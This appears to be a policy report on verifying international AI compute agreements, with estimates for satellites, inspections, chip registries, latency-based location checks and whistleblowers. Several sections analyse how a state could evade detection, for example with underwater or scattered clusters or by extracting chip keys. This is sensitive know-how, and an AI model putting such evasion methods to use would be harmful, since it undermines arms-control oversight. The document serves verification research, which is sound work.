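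These ownership estimates come mostly from chip makers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports, not from watching deliveries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. It also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, although another developer may be using them. It doesn't give the chips' locations. A verifier could use the figures to ask a company where its chips are, but would need other evidence to check the answer.

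### Heat, radar and exhaust

Infrared satellites measure the heat that surfaces radiate. The American Landsat satellites cover each place every 16 days with pixels 100 meters wide, and their temperature readings are accurate to about 3°C, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities. If a 10-megawatt data center released all its heat within one such pixel, the heat would average 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as midday sunlight. But cooling equipment releases much of this heat as warm air and water vapor, which carry it away from the surfaces the satellite measures, so this figure doesn't show how much warmer the pixel would look.

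Newer satellites have much smaller pixels. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels, and said it revealed activity inside. Chillers and transformers stood out as warm, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image is promising, but it comes from a company selling the technology and shows a bitcoin mine, which gives off heat just as an AI cluster does. SatVu's first satellite took the image before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, and the company had no working replacement in orbit at the time. It launched one in March 2026.

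Each of these sharp images covers only 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu. An area the size of Inner Mongolia, about 1.2 million square kilometers, would take about 75,000 images, so the satellite is better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

An analyst would also want to measure the water temperature near a data center cooled by seawater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that SatVu's satellite doesn't record the two infrared bands that scientists compare to correct sea temperature readings for moisture in the air. Satellites that record both bands have much larger pixels. In 2006 researchers used these coarser images to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but the plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts, roughly 30 to 40 times the power of a large underwater AI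 cluster.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and measure the echoes, so they can make images at night and through clouds. According to the same paper, radar should show the construction and logistics of an underwater site. On land, it could fill the gaps that clouds leave in a series of optical images. But an echo depends on the shape and material of the surface, and doesn't reveal its temperature or the equipment behind a wall. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar as a subject for future research on data centers, so its value for this purpose is still mostly unproven.

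Results from measuring exhaust gas are better documented. Colossus 2, a newer site owned by SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it), gets power from a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured the plant's pollution with NASA's TEMPO instrument. TEMPO observes the contiguous United States every hour with pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometers.

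A single hourly image was too noisy to show the plume clearly, so Gauld and colleagues rotated each image to make the wind point the same way, averaged two weeks of images, and subtracted the pollution present before the plant opened. They then estimated emissions from the amount of gas in the plume and the wind speed. When they tested the method on seven power plants whose emissions were known from direct monitoring, its estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so they corrected for this.

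Nitrogen oxide emissions from the Southaven plant were first detected in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms per hour. After February 2026 they averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms per hour, about 19 times the rate expected from the plant's permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. The company had been relying on temporary turbines, most without those controls. Emissions also lagged behind the installation of turbines, which suggests that the plant was running at only part of its capacity.

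This method has a narrow use in AI verification. If the plant had emitted the expected 47 kilograms per hour, TEMPO would have missed it. Turbines as dirty as those at Southaven emit about 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, so running enough of them to supply the 10,000-chip site with 15 megawatts would emit only 14 kilograms per hour. A much larger site could escape detection if it ran on grid power or cleaner turbines. South Korea's GEMS instrument makes similar hourly measurements over much of Asia, including eastern China, and Europe launched an instrument for its own region in 2025. Elsewhere, a verifier would have to rely on sparser data from satellites that pass over about once a day.

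### Searching with machine learning

If software could recognize data centers, a verifier could search whole countries without waiting for a news report. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 for this purpose. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed four smaller ones, of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often other buildings were mistaken for data centers, and a search depends heavily on that rate. If software scanned a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 1,000 false alarms. One estimate they cite puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide at 335 to 1,325, so analysts could easily spend as much time on false alarms as on real sites.

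Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt detection figure depends on this single analysis. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that measured error rates for thermal detection of AI data centers.

### What an outsider could say about 10,000 chips

Suppose a state has not declared the 10,000-chip site, and an analyst is looking at images of it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A cooling system for 10 megawatts would look odd on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. The cooling system, a substation, and rows of generators would together give the analyst a good case that the building is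 a data center, unless someone had tried to disguise it.

The analyst would have to rely more on inference to claim that the site holds AI chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch's work suggests this is a little too pessimistic. At Horinger, two of the three zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need, while the third doesn't. But a bitcoin mine also needs heavy cooling, and Epoch knew from company disclosures that Huawei was behind the project. For SpaceXAI's Atlanta site, which is close in size to the example, Epoch also used disclosures and regulatory filings alongside satellite images to get its figures of 12,448 chips and 17 megawatts.

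Nothing visible from outside would establish that the chips are running a forbidden job. Heat is no better evidence of this than total energy use. Landsat images are also too infrequent, since they are taken 16 days apart and the cluster could pass the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in three days. More frequent images would better show when the site was busy, but not what it was computing.

Information about a site's purpose usually comes from people. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users, with no current plans for training. If DeepSeek later decided to train models there, the building could look the same.

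Outside observation would be more useful for checking a rule that chips stay off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this where inspectors can't otherwise verify what the chips are doing. If an owner claimed that all 10,000 chips were off, spinning fans or warm chillers would give other states good reason to demand an explanation. A single image of motionless fans would prove much less, because the owner could switch the chips on after the satellite had passed.

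## How small or well hidden a site must be to escape detection

Outside observation works best on large sites, so whether states can enforce an AI agreement depends on how small a prohibited project can be. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware limit into three problems: keeping chips in monitored sites from doing forbidden work, ensuring that all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. For each problem, they ask how low the compute threshold can go before the available policies stop working. They call this the "enforcement breaking point".

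In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors know where the monitored chips are and can cut power to the building as a last resort. New chips come from so few factories that states could track each chip or, in the worst case, halt production. Neither fallback helps with a hidden site, and the smaller the site, the harder it is to tell from its neighbors. Yet when they compared eight sets of proposals, they found more attention to monitored chips than to hidden ones. They don't argue that all researchers should switch to detection, since progress there may be harder.

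### How good is the 10-megawatt limit?

Satellite analysts recognize data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, which varies with the size of the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else the equipment is found | Data centers above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
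| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The smallest of these sites would fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They rely on Clymer's classifier, but his sample had only four data centers below that size and provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The classifier missed all four, but four sites are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that recognized half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

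The economics of cooling are better evidence for the limit. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are worth their cost only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a smaller site would normally lack the most distinctive equipment. Ten megawatts is a reasonable rough estimate of the limit for sites that nobody is hiding, but Clymer's test is too small to establish it.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many data centers below 100 megawatts are less likely to be in the news but could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

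All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They reached this conclusion by reasoning about each detection method, without testing whether they could find a hidden cluster. The studies of underwater sites and scattered training below include no such test either.

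### Too many false leads

Real violations would be rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent sites. The counts in the table come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of legitimate data centers as secret AI clusters. Using the high end of each range:

- Above 10 MW: 1% × 1,325 ≈ 13 false leads
- Above 0.1 MW: 1% × 30,000 = 300 false leads

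Suppose there is one real hidden site and the test has a 90% chance of flagging it. A flagged site above 10 megawatts would have about a 6% chance of being the real one (0.9 ÷ 14.15). For a flagged site above 0.1 megawatts, the chance would be 0.3%.

Thirteen leads are few enough for inspectors to check. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the United States and Russia used to inspect each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. At that rate, inspectors could visit all 13 sites in about nine months, but 300 would take them almost 17 years.

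Declarations would shorten the list, because the verifier could cross off data centers already being monitored. But the 2023 counts are probably too low, since they miss many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. They also exclude other buildings that use power around the clock, such as cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, and a 1% error rate on one million of them would produce 10,000 false leads.

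A second test would help if it made different mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, which they treat as independent. If the two tests were independent and each wrongly flagged 1% of sites, both would wrongly flag only 0.01%, and the 300 false leads would fall to three. The chance of catching the real site would also fall, from 90% to 81%. In practice, the two tests would share some mistakes. A large hospital has both big chillers and a heavy load at night, so both could wrongly flag it.

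### Under the sea

A state could also put a large cluster where satellites can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, examines a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Small underwater data centers already exist, because seawater is a cheap coolant. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, in a steel capsule that used 240 kilowatts. The AI cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much. Teague and colleagues assume it would be split among 75 to 100 capsules of two megawatts each, which is more than any fully submerged capsule has verifiably used.

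Power and cooling would be the easy part of building an underwater site. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and an earlier Microsoft capsule used only 3% of its power for cooling.

Repairs would be much harder. Microsoft's underwater servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, but a broken one went unrepaired until the capsule came up. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. A technician has to fix some faults by hand, such as a loose or dirty optical connection. A state could install many spare chips and links instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this to cause severe delays. They conclude that only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency would find the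 project worthwhile.

Once in operation, the site would be hard to find by its heat. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal water, currents would dilute the heat until the temperature change at the surface was smaller than the sea's natural variation. In still water, such as a lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which thermal satellites would be more likely to detect.

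Sound is slightly more promising. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening buoy could detect them from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But their estimate of the loudness could be wrong by 15 decibels, which would change the range tenfold under their basic formula.

A state's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from its coast, so the buoy would probably have to be inside them. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so identifying the source would probably take an underwater drone with sonar. Teague and colleagues think an agreement would need to permit such searches explicitly. A state that refused searches would attract suspicion.

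The project would be easiest to detect during construction. Building large pressure capsules requires skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards, and radar can track ships that switch off their transponders. A verifier could still miss a cable that a state laid before the agreement or passed off as a commercial project. Even then, repair ships would probably have to keep returning to the site.

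### Underground and in ordinary buildings

Teague and colleagues consider mines, artificial caverns and ordinary industrial buildings more likely hiding places than the seabed, mainly because technicians can reach the chips. Excavation can pass for mining or civil engineering. An existing industrial building wouldn't need excavation, and its deliveries and staff would attract little attention. They think both kinds of site might be easier to detect in operation than an underwater one, but that the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs this. The ranking is plausible, but it is a judgment, and they do no calculations for land sites like those for the seabed.

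Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site's fans and compressors, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but only from nearby. They can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data center from anything else underground. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and they think a state might be able to power such a site covertly because the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

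Even if the building were hidden, its 130 megawatts of heat would still have to leave through air or water. If a site were disguised as a factory, a verifier could compare the electricity it uses with the goods it ships, but would need the site's records or a visit.

A state might also hide chips inside a data center it has declared. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks to make sure data centers have no hidden rooms.

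### Training across many small sites

A developer can spread the chips across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips share their proposed changes to the model's weights at every step, which requires connections thousands of times faster than home broadband. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centers from training across many scattered machines, and calls it unclear how far either can keep up with the frontier.

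Rahman built a simulator to estimate what this would mean for AI agreements. Each simulated site stays within the 16 H100-equivalent limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, has an ordinary internet connection, and runs for up to about two years. The table's last column shows how much compute a single efficient data center would need to produce an equally good model.

| Compute limit exceeded | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in one data center |
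|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (a California law) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Scattered training wastes compute in two main ways. The copies of the model drift apart between averaging steps, and each site has limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. The $3.8 billion project would therefore exceed the California threshold but produce a model that one data center could match with about a fifth of the compute.

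The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The project in the first row is only about twice as large, and the one in the last row is about 200 times as large. Rahman also based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The simulator is therefore most credible for the threshold in the draft treaty, where evasion takes the fewest resources.

Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher, recommends changing that treaty to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. According to the simulator, an evader would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and the cost of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP would rise by about half.

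Sixteen H100s use roughly 16 to 24 kilowatts, far too little to detect by satellite or from electricity records. But a network of many such sites needs more purchases and staff than a single data center, and an inspector who finds one site may find evidence of the others. Rahman judges that a chip registry with location checks, or a whistleblower program, would work well against private groups, but rates no countermeasure above "medium" against a state. These ratings are Rahman's judgments and don't come from the simulator.

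*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also describes the scholar Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over all distributed computing infrastructure. Rahman's results support this objection for low thresholds. For high thresholds, an evader would still have to buy billions of dollars' worth of specialized chips without attracting attention, which a private group would struggle to do but a state might manage.

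### Why the limit keeps moving

Suppose a prohibited project today needs 10 megawatts for 90 days, and better training methods cut the compute it needs threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years, with the same chips, it would need:

10 MW ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.4 MW

A site that small would look like many ordinary buildings. But the rate of progress is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold reduction each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons between models imply reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

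| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Power needed after three years | Time until the project needs only 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 MW | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 0.4 MW | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 0.05 MW | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 0.01 MW | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.00005 MW | 1.1 years |

The 60-fold rate is hard to believe for three years in a row, because 0.00005 megawatts is about 50 watts, a small fraction of what one H100 uses. The lower rates may also be too high for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new network design and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large training runs more than small ones. The estimate relies partly on extrapolation, but if it is right, a small hidden project would benefit less than the table suggests.

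Better chips, however, reduce the power a hidden site needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, or fourfold over three years. After three years, a cheater with the latest chips could run the project from the example on about 0.09 megawatts, less power than the smallest site in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison uses.

A cheater can also use fewer chips for longer. Rahman estimates that developers today have little reason to train for more than about four and a half months, because someone who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake them. If a treaty slowed progress, this limit would rise to about two years, which would make smaller, longer projects more attractive. Spread over two years, the 90-day project would need only 1.2 megawatts, even without any gains in efficiency.

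Still, slower progress would help the verifier overall. Rahman assumes efficiency would improve by 50% a year under the draft treaty. At that rate, the 10-megawatt project would still need about 3 megawatts after three years. Barnett argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. States would then have to verify those limits too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify them, some aimed at secret projects, but ranks them only by informal judgment.

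The verifier also has to find a project before training ends. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a state finished training a dangerous model in secret, others would have to search for much smaller clusters.

### What remains after states track new chips

If every new chip went to a monitored site, the verifier would only have to search for chips that already existed when tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect a single search at the start of the agreement to be enough. Barnett considers tracking new chips "considerably easier" than finding chips already sold. Tracking would also deny a cheater the latest chips and their gains in performance per watt.

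Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further work on ownership records, 100 times as many as in the 10,000-chip site from the earlier examples. Hidden chips would also become more useful over time. If efficiency improved threefold a year, 1,000 chips could do after two years what had once taken 9,000.

The benefit of tracking depends heavily on when it starts. Barnett warns that states expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand, and that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Rahman adds that today's chips lack the location checks that would make a registry most effective, and that many can't gain them through an update. This gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

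## What inspectors, chip records and insiders can establish

An inspector inside a data center can count its chips, which a satellite cannot do, and an employee may know what those chips have been running. How reliably either would expose a cheating state is still a matter of judgment. The evidence consists of published designs, precedents from other fields, and Baker and colleagues' 18 interviews with experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. The interviewers asked the experts to point out errors in their analysis or answer technical questions, not to estimate detection rates. They list pilot programs among the remaining work.

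### Inspecting a declared site

Suppose the state with the 10,000-chip site has joined an agreement and declared the site. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech scheme for checking such a declaration. States report where their AI chips are, a central registry records each chip's owner and location, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is there.

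Inspectors, escorted by the host state, would first check the building for hidden rooms, because chips kept there would not be on the list. Baker and colleagues would copy the IAEA's checks for hidden rooms, which include visits during construction. In a finished building, inspectors would have to measure the rooms and trace the power cables and cooling pipes.

Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult where a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers. The comparison is rough even at a uniform site, because 10,000 H100s could draw anything from 10 to 15 megawatts. Another 1,000 chips, drawing 1 to 1.5 megawatts, could therefore go unnoticed. Metering the declared racks separately and subtracting their use from the site's total would narrow the range.

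Next, the inspectors would count the chips and compare their identifiers with the declaration. Ordinary serial numbers are easy to fake. A better identifier is a private key, a secret number inside the chip that it uses to sign messages. No other device can forge those signatures unless someone extracts the key. Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors look for signs of tampering and confirm that the chips are of approved types.

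After the inspectors leave, the host could remove chips, bring in undeclared ones or change the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to detect such changes. Data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would need ones that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart also propose joint monitoring of the perimeter and gates, much as American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile plants. A server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kilograms, but a single chip would fit in a backpack, so guards would have to search bags as well as trucks.

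### How many chips to check

On later visits the inspectors would not need to look at all 10,000 chips. Suppose 100 were missing and the inspectors looked for 300 chosen at random. The chance of finding all 300 in place would be about:

(9,900 ÷ 10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The inspectors would therefore have a 95% chance of discovering that something was wrong. If fewer chips were missing, the inspectors would need a larger sample, but a cheater would also need longer to train a model with those chips. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples (16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization).

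| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of noticing | Time the missing chips would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 29 days |
| 100 | About 300 | 290 days |
| 16 | About 1,700 | 5 years |

If inspectors visited every quarter and checked a sample of 300 chips, they would very probably discover the theft of 100 chips before the thieves could use them to finish a training run banned by the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The theft of 1,000 chips would be much easier to notice, but the thieves could finish a banned run between two visits. The cameras and gate monitoring therefore matter most for large thefts.

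This calculation assumes that the host can't prepare for the sample. If it could find out which chips the inspectors wanted to see, or borrow chips from another site, it could hide the fact that some were missing. Chips also break, and a host could report stolen ones as scrapped. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. No sample, however large, can reveal chips that the state left off the list.

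### What could begin now

According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in-person inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. This is not independent support, since the paper came from the same institute. The paper itself estimates how long it would take to design each measure and put it in place:

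| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking identifiers on site | Less than 1 year |
| Inspecting and monitoring chip factories | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of perimeters and gates | Less than 2 years |
| Secure chip identifiers | 1 to 3 years |
| Locating chips by signal delay | 2 to 4 years |

The estimates assume governments act with the determination the United States showed after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart made them quickly and have low confidence in them. The order of the measures is more believable than the numbers, because the first three mostly need people and access, while the last two may need new hardware. Until secure identifiers are ready, inspectors would have to rely on identifiers that a capable state might fake.

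Baker and colleagues are less enthusiastic about these methods. They class cameras, building checks and visits to suspected sites as supplements, because each covers only a small part of the problem or can clearly be circumvented. They judge a method by whether it could settle one of their four claims by itself, whereas Scher and Thiergart ask what physical access could achieve while better technology is still years away.

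### A visit to a suspected site

Suppose satellite analysts suspect that the same state has a second, undeclared data center 300 kilometers away. Routine visits cover only declared sites, so the agreement would need challenge inspections. Wasil and colleagues suggest modeling these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state can call for an inspection at short notice. Inspectors might not have an exact address. The nuclear test ban treaty, which isn't in force, would let its inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers.

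The notice has to be short because chips are portable. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. A state with enough trucks and workers could remove these, but it would have more trouble removing the substation, cooling plant and cabling. Inspectors who found this equipment but no chips could reasonably demand to know where the chips had gone. If the chips were still there, inspectors could check their identifiers to see whether they were registered.

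Inspectors can only visit a place that someone already suspects. Baker and colleagues expect inspections to work poorly against data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, or whose operators keep secrets well. For such sites, the first lead would more likely come from chip records or an insider.

### From the factory to the rack

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because fewer than 20 facilities make the leading AI chips. Making the newest generation also requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a factory's floor area and its number of these machines to calculate the most chips it could produce, then compare that limit with the number it has registered.

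Each chip would then need an unbroken record. Every company that packaged it, built it into a server, sold it or installed it would report the handover, and inspectors would check random samples along the way. Suppose a worldwide registry listed 20 million chips and 10,000 of them had disappeared. A random check of about 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. An international inspectorate could probably check that many, though they would be scattered over many countries. One missing chip could be a clerical error, so inspectors would need to investigate further.

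American export controls show that sales records are not enough unless someone also checks on the chips after delivery. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how smugglers set up a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, import chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China. The company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, but others contain 10,000, enough to fill the site in the example. The agency that enforces the controls has very limited resources, so these cases don't prove that smugglers would defeat a well-staffed registry.

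A registry would also have to cover chips that a state makes for itself. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacturing and the use of older chips as ways to avoid detection through customs records. China would therefore have to admit inspectors to its chip factories.

The largest gap in the registry would be chips sold before it began. There are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Inspectors can confirm the chips that owners declare, but they couldn't use the registry to detect undeclared old chips that were never listed in it. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding tracking equipment to old chips or gradually retiring them. Retirement would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and by one estimate Nvidia shipped nearly four million data center chips in 2023 alone.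 Adding tracking equipment would be cheaper, but inspectors would have to find the chips first.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors wouldn't have to visit a chip to check its location if it could prove where it was over the internet. Transformer describes one popular method for this kind of attestation. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Since the signal has to go to the chip and back:

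Maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a message. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server. It can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is about 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

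A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and slow equipment all cause delays. A chip that takes 13 milliseconds to answer might still be in Malaysia. A cheater can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance between the server and the chip. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. But locating a chip to within one kilometer would require measuring the delay to within about 7 microseconds, which is unrealistic over the ordinary internet. A verifier can therefore tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building in a city it is in. The method would be useful against smuggling across borders, but it wouldn't reveal that a state had moved chips from a declared data center to a hidden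 one nearby.

The method also depends on keeping the private key secret. If a state extracted the key and copied it to a machine near the server, that machine could answer while the real chip was being used somewhere else. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s, so existing chips can at least give signed replies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that those chips could protect their keys from a capable state, and expect more secure ones to take at least two years to develop. GPS would be no better, because its signals are easy to fake. Chips without an internet connection may not be able to answer, so an agreement would need another way to check them, such as a visit.

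Companies are starting to use location tracking against smugglers. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its technology for tracking advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The US Congress may make tracking compulsory, but news reports differ on what its main bill, the Chip Security Act, requires. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version let companies count existing security practices toward compliance and didn't force them to add location tracking. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from a House committee that supports the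 bill, describes location verification as mandatory.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the bill.

The bill is meant to help the United States find American chips that were diverted abroad. Even if it becomes law, it won't be enough to verify a treaty, because China would have little reason to trust location data from an American company, and the United States would learn nothing about chips that China makes itself.

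### Insiders under a government that punishes disclosure

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the workers who build and maintain the data centers. Baker and colleagues propose learning what these people know through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

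Whistleblowers have exposed serious violations in finance. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who revealed that the investment firm Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and $83 million in rewards for the three. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In both cases the government wants the information, but under an AI agreement the government might be the one breaking the rules.

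Such a government could monitor employees' phones and computers and block their messages. Baker and colleagues would therefore require it to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same amount of time, so the government couldn't tell who had reported something. Inside, employees would read the parts of the state's declaration that concerned their work, on a screen that neither side's representatives could see. An engineer who had spent the month training a new model would recognize that a declaration of ordinary chatbot use was false, and could report this without handing over any code.

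The government could still keep the people who knew about the violation away from the building. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division have about 100,000 employees each, too many for all of them to visit. Verifiers could check publications and social media for experts who were missing, and they could detect impostors by asking them about their supposed work. Protecting the whistleblowers afterward would be harder. If only five people knew about a project, an accusation would put all five under suspicion, even if nobody had seen which of them spoke. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum and financial rewards. To discourage false reports, the verifier could pay only for reports it had confirmed independently.

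Interviews can help reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report it. Inspectors could question employees separately about the same events and look for contradictions, such as two engineers giving different accounts of how a cluster was used in a particular week. But a government could rehearse the answers with employees, and those who feared punishment would have good reason to stick to them. Reliable lie detectors would help, but they don't exist, and Baker and colleagues, citing the potential for abuse, don't recommend developing them. The two sides would also have to agree on which subjects inspectors could raise, to keep them from using interviews to collect secrets.

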